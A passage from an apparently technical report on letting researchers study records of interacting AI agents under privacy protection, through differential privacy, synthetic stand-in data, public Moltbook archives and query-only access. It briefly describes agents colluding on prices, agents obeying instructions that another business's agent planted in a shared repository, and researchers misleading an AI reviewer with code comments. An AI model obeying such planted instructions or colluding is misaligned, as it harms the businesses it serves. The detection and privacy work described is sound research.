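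The unit should therefore usually be the account holder. A firm with 500 employees on one account could instead agree to make each employee the unit, which would protect the employees but make the guarantee for the firm's own secrets 500 times weaker. Protection is also weaker for people who appear in many other people's accounts. A landlord whose messages appear in 100 tenants' accounts gets only a 100ε guarantee, even though he never used the service. Protecting such third parties better would require a smaller ε for everyone, or a rule that removes their details before counting.

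Protecting account holders makes it much harder to detect a coordinated attack by one account holder's agents, whether 7 agents take part or 700. Suppose researchers use a published statistic as an alarm, and set it so that it goes off by mistake in 1% of releases. By the definition of differential privacy, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the alarm can go off in at most 2.7% of releases when the attack is in the data. Even with ε = 3, it would miss the attack at least about 80% of the time.

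OpenAI itself ran the agents in the July incident, so protecting its account would have hidden an event of great public interest without protecting any user. A company should say in advance that its internal accounts do not count as units of privacy, and should publish results about them without noise. When an incident is confined to one customer, somebody has to examine the records under other safeguards. METR's investigation found 700 attacking agents where there had seemed to be one or two, and no noisy statistic that treated OpenAI as a single unit could have revealed this.

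### Questions that survive

Patterns that recur across many account holders remain visible, and the simplest way to measure them is to count account holders instead of agents. Suppose 10,000 businesses use agents to check invoices, and in 120 of them an agent copied another's error at least once. Each business can change this count by at most 1, even if it runs 700 agents, so with ε = 1 the published figure is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. If a new model doubles the number to 240, researchers will see the increase clearly.

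The company can search for the pattern as precisely as it likes before counting. As with ordinary tallies, it can join the traces of each episode internally and publish only the number of businesses where the pattern occurred. The calculation uses order, links and shared channels, but the company doesn't release any of them.

Researchers sometimes need a rate per episode instead. In the earlier example, they did not know in how many of the 300 agreements one checker had read the other's notes. Suppose the true number is 80. If the company uses at most five episodes from each account holder, the sensitivity is 5, and at ε = 1 the published number is within about 15 of the truth. That is accurate enough to show that many of the agreements were not independent. The cap loses some information about businesses with more than five episodes, so the company should report how many episodes it left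 out. Each further question about the same account holders uses more of the total ε.

Exchanges between different account holders are harder to count with differential privacy. Suppose researchers want the number of retailers whose pricing agents have changed prices in step with a rival's. Removing one retailer could change the answer by far more than 1, because 300 others may be in the count only because of their exchanges with it. Capping the number of rivals counted per retailer reduces the noise required, but it also hides a retailer that 300 others follow.

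The 2020 survey also lists out-link privacy, which protects only the links that start from a node. The company could count retailers whose agents changed a price soon after a rival did. Whether a retailer is counted depends only on its own agents' behaviour, so the sensitivity is 1 and the result is accurate to within about 3. The guarantee hides whom a retailer followed but not who followed it, so a dominant retailer could still be recognisable from other retailers' behaviour.

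## Building synthetic and public stand-in datasets

Researchers can use noisy counts to answer questions they already know how to ask, but they need records to write an analysis program, test a detector or learn what a failed hand-off looks like. A company that will not release its own records can give them a stand-in, either synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble the real ones) or a public dataset from a similar system.

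### Ways to make synthetic records

The simplest way to build a stand-in dataset is to have a language model rewrite each real record. The company masks names, has the model change the details, searches the result for copied phrases, and releases what passes. This process has no formal privacy guarantee. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a common and dangerous misconception, because artificial records can be near-copies of real ones. Rewriting worked well on the interviews that Li, Wen and Li studied, but they tested it against attacks from only three models.

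Agent records are harder to rewrite than interviews, because the model has to rewrite a whole episode at once to keep shared file names consistent. If the company doesn't also change the number of agents and the sequence of events, a supplier who knows the original sequence could recognise the episode.

A company can get a formal guarantee by training a generator with differential privacy:

1. Start with a model trained on public text, and divide the private data into records, one for each unit of privacy.
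2. Draw a random batch of records. For each one, compute the gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters that would make that record more likely.
3. Shorten every gradient longer than a limit C, so that no record can push the model further than C.
4. Add the gradients together, add random noise, and change the model by a small step in the resulting direction.
5. Repeat for many batches, then have the trained model write new records.

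For a batch of B records with gradients gᵢ, the direction of each step is

(1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

where the noise is proportional to C. The guarantee covers the trained model, so the company can generate any number of records without using more ε. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, this method usually gives the best quality, but it typically needs tens of thousands of privacy units. If the unit is a business account, a company may not have that many customers whose agents do the thing under study.

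Differentially private inference generates synthetic text without further training. A model processes many real records in parallel, and the system adds noise to its choice of each token. Each token uses some of the privacy budget, ε, so the yield is small. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 real texts yield about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each at ε = 10. That rate is too low for long agent traces.

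In Private Evolution, real records neither train nor prompt the model that writes the synthetic ones. They only vote. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced the method for images, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text:

1. A model writes a pool of candidate texts from a prompt that contains nothing private.
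2. A second model turns candidates and real records into embeddings, and each real record votes for the nearest candidate.
3. The company adds noise to every candidate's total. One record can change one total by 1, so the sensitivity is 1.
4. The candidates with the most votes survive.
5. The writing model paraphrases the survivors, or fills in blanks where words have been masked, and the new pool goes to the next vote.

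The candidates selected in the last round become the dataset, and the privacy loss accumulates over the rounds. To protect account holders instead of individual records, the company can scale down the votes of anyone who has several votes. The method can work with fewer than 1,000 records, but it can only select from what the writing model can generate. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues, 2025) replaces that model with image generators and physics simulators. A company could try the same approach with simulated agent episodes as the candidates.

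Traces can also be simulated without any real records. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) draws artificial user profiles from population statistics, has a planner write a task for each, and lets an agent carry it out with real tools. The resulting traces include the calls in order, with their arguments, results and errors. They can't reveal more about anyone's records than the statistics already do, and if the company released those statistics with differential privacy, the same guarantee covers the traces.

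The designer of such a dataset partly controls how often each kind of profile appears. The profiles come from a mixture that gives weight λ to the target population and 1 − λ to a uniform distribution over the kinds of profile. With 100 kinds and λ = 0.8, a kind that makes up 0.1% of the population makes up 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28% of the simulated profiles.

| Method | Use of real records | Formal guarantee | Main weakness |
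| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting | A model reads each one | None | Near-copies |
| Private training | They train the generator | Yes | Loses specific facts |
| Private inference | They prompt the generator | Yes | Few, short texts |
| Private Evolution | They vote on candidates | Yes | Only what the writing model can propose |
| Simulation from statistics | None | Only if the statistics have one | Behaviour comes from the designer |

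### What private generators keep and lose

Synthetic text can look right but have wrong contents. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts that no model could have known beforehand, drawn from one collection of documents about invented creatures and another of recent news. Each tested fact appeared in about 200 documents or more, so it was common knowledge within the collection rather than one person's secret. The researchers trained a generator on the documents, trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the generator's output, and then asked that copy questions about the facts. The table gives the share of correct answers for a model with 4 billion parameters.

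| Training data | Invented creatures | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real documents | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

At ε = 10, the news model did worse than one with no extra training. Yet the creature documents' score on MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other overall, only fell from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73. On both collections, Private Evolution at ε = 10, which the researchers tested with a smaller model, did no better than no extra training. They suspect that the limit on gradients in private training is part of the cause, because the model predicts names and numbers poorly, and the limit most reduces the large gradients they produce. In agent records, names and numbers include the file paths and identifiers that link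 one trace to another.

Synthetic dialogue must also keep its turns in order. In *Struct-Bench*, Wang, Reis and colleagues (2025) wrote a grammar for each of several datasets and counted how many synthetic records followed it. One dataset was ShareGPT, in which a person and a chatbot alternate. Another held reviews of conference papers, where several reviewers, authors and later commenters reply to one another in a branching thread. In the table, recall is the share of real records with a similar synthetic one, and task accuracy is how well a classifier trained on the synthetic data labelled real records.

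| Dataset | Method and model | ε | Valid structure | Recall | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShareGPT | Prompt only, GPT-4o | 0 | 87% | 26% | 38% |
| ShareGPT | Private Evolution, GPT-4o | 4 | 86% | 15% | 39% |
| ShareGPT | Private training with instructions, GPT-2 | 4 | 55% | 31% | 35% |
| Paper reviews | Prompt only, GPT-4o | 0 | 17% | 3% | 47% |
| Paper reviews | Private Evolution, GPT-4o | 4 | 19% | 2% | 52% |
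| Paper reviews | Private training with instructions, GPT-2 | 4 | 8% | 18% | 40% |

The prompt-only rows used no private data, yet they nearly match Private Evolution on structure. The apparent fidelity to the real conversations therefore comes mostly from GPT-4o's general training. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so private training of a larger model might do better than these figures suggest. But more than 80% of the synthetic branching threads were malformed, and branching threads are the data here that most resemble a multi-agent record.

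Wang and colleagues raised the rate of validly structured conversations on ShareGPT to as much as 94% by having a model repair badly formatted conversations and generate new answers to each question. The repairs can move words from one speaker to another. In their example, the reply "I'm fine" is reassigned to the person who asked the question. A chatbot dataset can still be usable with such errors, but in an agent record they would change who reported the wrong debt to whom.

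*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) generates dialogues that reproduce the mix of structural patterns in a real collection of conversations. It offers no formal privacy guarantee and recommends adding private training where one is needed. The generated dialogues also reproduce any bias in whose conversations the collection contains.

The closest work on agents is *SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026), in which five organisations share experience of which tools suit which requests. They jointly train a private generator of requests and publish a noisy count of each tool's uses, which determines how many requests the generator produces for that tool. At ε = 4, the share of test requests for which the right tool appeared among the top five suggestions rose from 32.3% to 57.2% for tools with usage records. For tools without any, it fell by about two points.

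This experiment provides only limited evidence about production data. Language models wrote the requests in the test, and the five organisations were parts of one dataset. The noise came from public random seeds, so the experiment measured usefulness without protecting any data. In a later comparison, ordinary synthetic requests with the noisy counts did better than the full system on tools with records, but worse on the others. Much of the useful private information was apparently just each tool's popularity.

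Each of Chakraborty and Gupta's records contains one request and its tools, with no exchanges between agents. A limited search found no differentially private method for generating multi-agent interactions from real records. Ponomareva and colleagues' roughly 100-page survey leaves out graphs and trajectories. Multi-agent simulations without a privacy guarantee are common. For example, *DiscussLLM* (2025) describes systems in which language models with assigned personas talk to each other. Those conversations are based on the personas, not on any company's traffic.

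### Why realistic messages do not make a realistic system

Suppose checking agent B reports a wrong debt in 10% of invoice cases and C always copies B, so both are wrong in 10% of cases. A generator that learns B's and C's messages separately will reproduce each agent's error rate exactly, but both will be wrong together in only 1% of its synthetic cases. The joint errors that make A pay the wrong sum will be ten times rarer than in the real data, but a reader comparing single messages couldn't tell the two datasets apart.

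The same gap affects other properties of a system. Message text doesn't determine how long each reply took. It doesn't determine who sent it either, so a generator can match the share of messages that give instructions while spreading them over 700 senders instead of one coordinator. Cascades, in which one agent's error passes to others and from them to more, are especially sensitive. If each agent with the error passes it to R others on average, and R is below 1, the expected number of agents affected is

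1 / (1 − R)

With R = 0.9 the average cascade reaches ten agents, and with R = 0.8 it reaches five, so a generator that slightly underestimates copying can halve the average cascade size.

A generator trained with each whole episode as one record could, in principle, learn these dependencies. But episodes can be very long, like the 131-session run in *Transect*, and there are far fewer episodes than messages to learn from.

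### Checking structure inside the company

Only the company can compare a synthetic dataset with the real one. A fair comparison needs a yardstick, because two samples of real data also differ. The company can split its episodes into two random halves, keeping each account holder's episodes together, and measure the following on both halves and on a synthetic dataset of the same size:

- The degree distribution, meaning how many other agents each agent sent something to and received something from.
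- Reciprocity, which is the share of directed links that also run the other way.
- Cascade size, counted as the number of agents that repeated an item after they had access to it.
- The rate of the event that the researchers want to study, found by the same program in all three datasets.
- The time between a message and its reply, if the study depends on speed.

An invented result might look like this:

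| Measure | Real, half 1 | Real, half 2 | Synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median partners per agent | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Most partners of any agent | 412 | 388 | 21 |
| Reciprocity | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Cascades of ten or more agents, per 10,000 episodes | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Episodes with a copied error | 0.80% | 0.78% | 0.09% |

The dataset is useless for studying how errors spread, even though its median matches perfectly. A standard test for comparing whole distributions may not detect the missing hub either, because it measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, and one hub among 1,200 agents moves the curve by less than 0.001. The company therefore has to compare the largest values separately.

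Some similarities between a synthetic network and a real one are weak evidence that the synthetic one is realistic, because almost any network would share them. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compares a real network of agents with random networks in which each agent has as many links as it does in the real one. The real network split into tighter communities than the random ones, but the share of agents in its largest connected part was about the same. Reproducing that share would therefore show only that a generator had matched the number of links per agent.

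The real columns are computed from private data, so the company should keep them internal, or add noise to them and count the privacy loss towards ε. Adjusting a generator until it passes also adds to the privacy loss. Chakraborty and Gupta calculate that choosing settings on one private release and publishing another from the same records doubles both ε and δ.

### How a rare event vanishes

Suppose pricing agents collude in eight of a company's 10,000 episodes. Even with a perfect generator, a release of 1,000 synthetic episodes would contain an average of 0.8 with collusion and have a 45% chance of containing none.

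A private generator usually does worse. Suppose it counts the episodes of each type, adds noise with ε = 0.5 per episode, and writes records only for types whose noisy count reaches 20. Collusion, with eight episodes, has about a 1 in 800 chance of passing. If the company lowers the threshold to 5, collusion will probably pass, but so will about 4% of the types that never occurred. With 1,000 such types, the generator would write records for about 40 kinds of behaviour that no agent has shown.

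Generating more synthetic records doesn't restore the missing collusion. A researcher who searched a million synthetic episodes and found no collusion might apply the usual formula and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in a million, when the true rate is 800 in a million. The formula is valid only if every episode is new evidence about the world, but all the synthetic ones come from the same 10,000 real episodes and the same threshold.

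In a news test, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that private synthetic data began to help only with facts that appeared in around 600 articles. Differential privacy is meant to suppress facts that appear in a single record, but it also suppresses a failure seen in eight episodes to much the same degree, which is a problem for safety research.

### Public records of interacting agents

Public records of real agents avoid the errors that a generator introduces into synthetic data. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, members post in topic communities, comment, reply and vote. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) covers 78 days and contains 2.6 million posts, 1.2 million comments and profiles of about 176,000 agents.

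Such data keeps much of the interaction structure. Each comment has an author, a timestamp and the identifier of any comment it answers, so researchers can see who replied to whom and in what order. The communities are shared channels, and the text is complete. *MoltNet* (2026), another collection, includes details of the owner's account on the social network X, which is some evidence of who owns each agent. But the archives don't include what agents read or their private instructions, reasoning and tool calls. When two agents make the same claim, a researcher often can't tell whether one had seen the other's.

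*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) maps replies among 5,981 agents. The average agent replied to 11.7 others but the median agent to only one, so a minority did most of the replying. Reciprocity was 0.197, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 in some human networks. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) reports that in the first week, posts with any comments had 6.4 on average, but the replies went only 1.4 levels deep.

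Gaps in collection could explain part of this. If a collector records each directed link with probability p, the measured reciprocity is p times the true value, so recording half the links would reduce a reciprocity of 0.4 to 0.2. The gaps can be large. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that Moltbook counted 14.3 million comments by 29 March. The Observatory Archive runs two weeks longer but has less than 9% of that number. *Fast Response or Silence* also found an interval in the archive with 38,166 posts and no comments, and could not establish whether the agents or the collector had stopped.

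The missing comments are not a random selection, because Moltbook's interface does not return deep threads in full. *Form Without Function* (2026) fetched 7,243 busy posts again to recover them. Collectors who skip this step lose the longest exchanges, which studies of cascades need. Other material is overrepresented. About a third of the posts collected for *Behind the Prompt* (2026) were exact duplicates, and the busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) posted 6,384 times in 15 days.

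People also take part in Moltbook, which does not exclude them, although an early study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), treated the archive as free of human content. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to detect human involvement. The agent software wakes each agent at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. The study divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Posts exactly four hours apart score 0, and posts at random times score about 1. The study treats scores below 0.5 as automatic and scores above 1 as a sign of human intervention.

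*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that strictly regular posting indicates a machine but disputes that irregular posting indicates a human. An agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, because the site limited its requests, or because its owner closed the laptop it was running on. Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some people got past the site's checks to run spam campaigns. If fifty agents promote the same idea on schedule, they may have persuaded each other, or one person may have written all their files.

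Researchers can remove some of this doubt by running their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put agents with known personalities, models and rules on Moltbook and woke them every 20 minutes for a week. The researchers still did not know the instructions of the other agents that replied.

Selection also limits how well public chat data can stand in for production data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate WildChat, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only WildChat conversations from before September 2024 because later ones include large bursts of non-conversational activity. Neither WildChat nor Moltbook resembles data from agents that check invoices for businesses, so a rate measured on either is weak evidence about the rate among those agents.

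### What stand-ins are good for

A stand-in dataset for writing code needs the same fields as the real logs and the same faults, such as missing parent records, duplicate events and unsynchronized clocks. Its frequencies don't have to be realistic. Researchers can use it to find mistakes in their programs before anyone runs them on real records. Analysts can train on episodes with planted failures, such as the invoice case, and check their conclusions against the known answer.

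Stand-ins are also useful for testing detectors, because their makers can create as many rare events as they like. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,139 agent runs in which a warning sign appears some time before irreversible harm. They asked 16 models to watch each run and stop it after the sign but before the harm. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped at the right time with the right diagnosis in 41% of runs and too early in 31%. The smaller models' performance largely collapsed when the researchers replaced alarming words with neutral ones, a weakness that real traffic might have taken months to reveal.

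But each of those runs contains a hazard by design, so the benchmark cannot show how often a monitor would interrupt harmless work. Estimating how common a failure is depends on that rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of colluding agents in a synthetic dataset and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary episodes. In a million real episodes with 800 cases of collusion, it would flag 720 of those cases and about 10,000 ordinary episodes. If its false alarm rate on real episodes were 1.1% instead of 1%, it would raise about 1,000 more false alarms, which is more than the total number of collusion cases. Stand-in data cannot reveal a difference that small, so someone has to run the detector on the real episodes and check a sample of what it flags.

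## Letting researchers send queries without seeing records

Under query-only access, researchers submit questions or code, such as a detector, and the company runs them on the real records and releases only checked results. Researchers write and test their programs on stand-in data, but base their conclusions on results from the real records.

### From mock data to a released result

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* sets out the procedure for a log of what people asked a model and what it answered. OpenMined is a non-profit organisation that develops PySyft, free software for analysing data on someone else's server. In outline:

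1. The company sets up a server inside its own systems and loads two versions of the log. One is real. The other, the mock version, has the same size, columns and data types but invented values.
2. Researchers see the schema, which lists the tables and columns and the type of value in each, and download the mock version.
3. They write a program, test it on the mock data and submit it with a description of the project.
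4. Company staff read the code, try it on the mock data and discuss changes with the researchers.
5. If the staff approve, the program runs on the real log, and the researchers download the result.

The first two steps can already leak confidential information. A column named after an unreleased product reveals a trade secret, so the company may have to rename the column. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) lists "few samples of real data" as one possible source of mock data, but using them would expose the people in those samples.

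Reviewers also have to check what a program returns. In OpenMined's tutorial, a program rates the toxicity of 100 rows of output from GPT-2, an early language model. It returns one rating per text instead of an average, so on real conversations it would return an entry for every record. A dishonest researcher could deliberately leak more, for example by encoding a customer's name in the last digits of an average, or by making the program crash only if a certain account is in the data. Rounding the results removes the hidden digits. The company also has to hide crashes, for example by running the program separately on each account's records and substituting a default value wherever it fails. This makes it harder for honest researchers to notice mistakes in their code.

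In the tutorial, the company's reviewer runs the code on the real log and sees the answer before releasing it, so the company could withhold an embarrassing result. It would be fairer for the reviewer to approve the code using only the mock data, then release the real result unless it fails a privacy check. Researchers also have to trust that the company loaded its real log. OpenMined acknowledges this for its simplest set-up and proposes more elaborate ones that would make it harder to fake the log.

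### Fixed questions, free code and questions for a model

A company can offer a menu of fixed questions, such as how many traces used a given tool in a given month. It has to work out the privacy risk of each question only once, and can then answer thousands of requests with little extra work. But someone at the company has to extend the menu for each new kind of study. The UK government's case study *OpenMined* adds that a company can use such a menu to decide which audits are possible, and turn down the rest as too expensive.

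If researchers can submit any code they write, they can define their own measures, including ones that join traces from several agents. But a reviewer has to understand every program, and a program that joins ten tables can take longer to review than to write.

Some questions, such as whether one agent misled another, require a model to read each record. Anthropic Insights is a company-run service that answers such questions. A researcher could word a question so that the model copies out private details. To catch this, Anthropic relies partly on trial runs with WildChat, where staff would see what a malicious question produced. Those runs could miss a question that exposes private details only in material WildChat lacks, such as agent traces.

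For multi-agent research, it makes sense to combine a model with researchers' own code. The model first labels each message as an instruction, an answer or a refusal, and the company stores the labels as an extra column. Researchers' programs can then follow the labels from agent to agent without anyone outside the company reading the messages.

### The Christchurch Call pilots

OpenMined's best-known trials involved social media. Twitter explained in *investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* that outsiders could not fully replicate its study of how its platform amplified political content, because it had released only aggregate data. It planned to let researchers repeat the analysis remotely, first on synthetic data and later on the real data.

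OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics* says this work led to a larger project under the Christchurch Call, a group of governments and companies formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, to combat violent extremist content online. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced the project in September 2022. The UK case study lists deployments at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, but not at Twitter. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions a similar collaboration with Twitter but reports no findings from it.

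Four researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, sent queries to LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records | About 70 million, each the top post in a user's feed in one session | 10 million video recommendations |
| Main questions | How do posts and job adverts vary by industry? | Do the algorithms promote suggestive videos? |
| Control on results | A differential privacy budget, enforced by software | Staff approval of each query |

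The accounts conflict on whether Dailymotion's results contained noise. The UK case study says queries at both companies used differential privacy. Wagh and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenMined, say Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, although they call one of its results differentially private. OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, says LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget for each query. Neither OpenDP nor Wagh and colleagues give the value of ε, so readers can't tell how strong the guarantee was.

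At Dailymotion, the researchers used an internal score that combined signs of violence and sexual content. The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos with scores across the whole range, while two others recommended only videos below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues think Dailymotion may have separated the content on purpose, for advertisers or regulators, but a recommendation log can't confirm that. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

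The researchers also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly recommendations were spread. It is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 if one item gets nearly all of them. Dailymotion's main algorithm scored 0.68, and the top 10% of its videos received 75% of recommendations. LinkedIn's AI-based ranking scored 0.31 and its traditional one 0.28, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, so the pilot did not establish a difference between the two. Comparing LinkedIn with Dailymotion is risky because LinkedIn's data covered only the top post in each session.

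Wagh and colleagues also found that technology, finance and law were two to three times as common among LinkedIn posts as in US employment. The same gap would appear if office workers used LinkedIn more than other workers, so it is weaker evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias than they suggest.

Wagh and colleagues do not report how long approvals took. The first phase ended in November 2023, 14 months after the announcement, including the time spent building the software. Beers and Toner say the arrangement made extensive legal review unnecessary because researchers never saw the data. An AI company might not save as much time. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed every configuration in its 2026 pilot, even though the groups received only clusters and tallies.

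The most useful lesson for other projects is that mock data can mislead researchers. Wagh and colleagues say the LinkedIn study would have been impossible without it, but their mock data was small and followed a neat bell curve with few outliers, whereas the real data had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data ran into trouble on the real data, and the researchers had to learn its properties through repeated requests. Each request uses up some of the privacy budget before the study has answered anything. A company could avoid much of this by first publishing a few noisy statistics for each column, such as its median, 99th percentile and share of missing values.

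### Later trials

OpenMined has since worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. Beers and Toner describe a trial in which the institute tested a model without revealing its questions to Anthropic, while Anthropic kept the model secret. Either side could veto any computation. The test took under two hours once the model and questions were on a protected server. But this was a rehearsal with public material, GPT-2 and an open set of biology questions, and it examined a model rather than records of use. OpenMined has also worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, on a demonstration in which outside evaluators queried a non-public training dataset.

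None of these trials let researchers run arbitrary code on the production logs of AI agents. The social media pilots came closest, but their data was tabular and didn't include private messages or links between agents. The companies also kept the right to refuse any question, so the pilots show what researchers can learn when a company is willing to cooperate.

### How harmless answers combine

Two safe answers can together reveal a secret. Suppose a company answers any count of at least 100 account holders. A supplier knows that one of its customers, the wholesaler in the invoice case, is the only food wholesaler in its town. The supplier, posing as a researcher, asks for two counts:

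- account holders whose agents paid more than they owed in September: 412;
- the same, leaving out food wholesalers in that town: 411.

The counts differ by 1, so the wholesaler overpaid. If both counts had been 412, the supplier would have learned that the wholesaler had not overpaid. The minimum of 100 doesn't prevent this differencing attack because both counts are well above it.

Checking every pair of queries doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose 300 account holders have property A, 250 have property B and 549 have at least one of the two. No two of these counts differ by less than 50, yet

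300 + 250 − 549 = 1

so exactly one account holder has both properties.

Subtraction can also recover a suppressed count. In Anthropic's example, a cluster has 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, so the remaining one must have high frustration. This works only if the categories cover every conversation, the total is public, and the percentages are precise enough. With 10,000 conversations and percentages rounded to whole numbers, the missing category could contain anywhere from 0 to about 200 conversations.

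The reader still doesn't know whose conversation it was, but could work it out if the cluster is about an unusual event and only one person involved is known to have been angry. To prevent this, the company can hide a second category too, or merge medium with high and publish the combined 30%. Either way, researchers lose the 29% figure, which was safe to publish by itself.

With enough queries, an attacker can recover nearly all of a database. Suppose three account holders have secret values A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and the company reveals the sum of any two values but never a single value. If A + B = 1, B + C = 2 and A + C = 1, then B and C must both be 1, and A must be 0.

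In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors in the answers do not stop an attacker from reconstructing the data. They considered a database with one yes-or-no fact about each of n people, and an attacker who can ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". If the errors are much smaller than √n, the attacker can recover almost all the facts by asking about roughly n(log n)² random groups. The attacker uses a standard method called linear programming to find values between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers to within the known error, then rounds each value to 0 or 1. With so many random groups, any values that fit must round to the right answer for nearly everyone.

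For 10,000 account holders, √n is 100 and the attack needs around a million answers. Nobody could get that many queries approved by hand, but a single program can return a table with a million entries. The attacker must also be able to choose groups freely, which is difficult with a fixed menu of queries, but custom code can sort accounts into random groups by their pseudonyms. To link the recovered facts to particular people, the attacker also has to know whose account is whose.

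The result also shows why limiting the number of answers helps honest researchers. To answer unlimited questions safely, the company would need errors of about 100, which would obscure a pattern found in 120 of 10,000 businesses. By contrast, a single count with ε = 1 is within 3 of the truth 95% of the time.

### The defences and what they cost

A log of every query and result lets the company compare new requests with old ones. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since 1,000 queries form about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. The company can also see from the log what researchers suspect before they publish. Refusing a query can also reveal its answer. If the company refused the supplier's second count only when it came out as 411, the supplier could infer from the refusal that the wholesaler had overpaid. The company should instead base its decision on the question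 and refuse any count that leaves out a group that small, whatever the answer.

Noise makes a difference of 1 hard to see. If each of the supplier's two counts has ε = 0.5, the typical error in their difference is about 4. But if the supplier could repeat both counts 400 times with fresh noise and average the results, the typical error would fall to 0.2. A privacy budget prevents this by limiting the ε that all answers can use together, and these 800 answers would use a total of ε = 400. The company can also store each noisy answer and reuse it when someone repeats the question, although a reworded question may still get fresh noise.

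*Conducting a Differential Privacy User Study* describes an earlier version of PySyft in which the data owner gave each researcher a separate privacy budget (ε), and results came back immediately without approval. This is convenient, but if 20 researchers with ε = 1 each pool their answers, the combined guarantee weakens to ε = 20. A single budget shared by all researchers is safer, but later teams get only what earlier ones left unused. New records don't fully restore the budget, because many account holders run agents every month and so appear in both old and new records.

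Minimum thresholds on group size are the simplest defence. They stop careless disclosures, such as a table cell that contains one customer, but they don't stop someone from isolating a customer by subtracting one query's result from another. They also remove the rare failures that safety researchers most want to find.

Human reviewers can notice things that these rules miss. For example, a reviewer might ask why a study of overpayment needs to leave out food wholesalers in one town. But reviewers are slow and can't do the arithmetic for millions of combinations. Wagh and colleagues propose a software agent in which a language model applies the data owner's written rules to each request. This would be faster, but a researcher could try to mislead the model with comments in the code. Model-based checks have also missed disclosures in cluster descriptions. Such an agent would be better suited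 to sorting requests for human review than to approving them.

### Three queries on an interaction graph

Code that runs on the full records can use all five features of interaction structure before it aggregates anything, so it can follow the graph even if it returns only a small table.

The first query tests whether errors spread, as when agent C read agent B's note in the invoice case and reported the same wrong debt. To find out whether reading the note made the difference, a program can look for episodes in which B was wrong and compare the Cs that had read the note with those that had not. It uses links to find checkers with the same task, order and the shared file to see whether C read the note before answering, and content to compare the figures. Ownership lets it pick one such episode at random from each business, so no business counts twice. An invented result might be:

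| | C repeated the wrong figure | C gave another figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C had read B's note | 512 | 128 |
| C had not read it | 86 | 774 |

C repeated the error in 80% of cases after reading the note and in 10% otherwise. Each business appears in one cell, so with ε = 1 the noise in each count is usually no more than 3 and barely affects the comparison. The table is good evidence that the error spread, but not proof, since agents might both consult notes and make errors more often when a contract is confusing. Researchers could check by requesting separate tables for short and long contracts.

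The second query measures how far an error spreads. The program has to track when agents communicated, as well as which agents did. If B passed something to C at 09:00 and received the error from A at 10:00, the error can't have reached C through that exchange. The program therefore sorts all the events by time and goes through them once, starting with the message or file where an agent first wrote the error, which is the first entry in a list of sources. Whenever another agent reads a listed source, the program marks that agent as exposed and adds any message or file in which it later repeats the error to the list. At the end, the program counts the exposed agents that repeated the error.

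A safe output is the number of account holders whose largest cascade involved one agent, two to four, five to nine, or ten or more. The open-ended top range hides the exact size of unusually large cascades. Researchers can see whether large cascades became more common after a model's release, but not the shape of any one cascade.

The third query looks for instructions that pass from one account holder to another. Suppose an agent leaves a message in a public code repository telling other agents to install a program, and other businesses' agents obey. The query counts the businesses whose agents followed an instruction that another business's agent had left in a shared channel, and returns that count with noise added. As with the count of retailers that followed a rival's prices, the guarantee hides which businesses obeyed but does not fully protect the one that left the message, because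 removing that business's records could change the count by hundreds. The company should release the number only if many businesses left such messages, and otherwise pass the case to its own safety staff.

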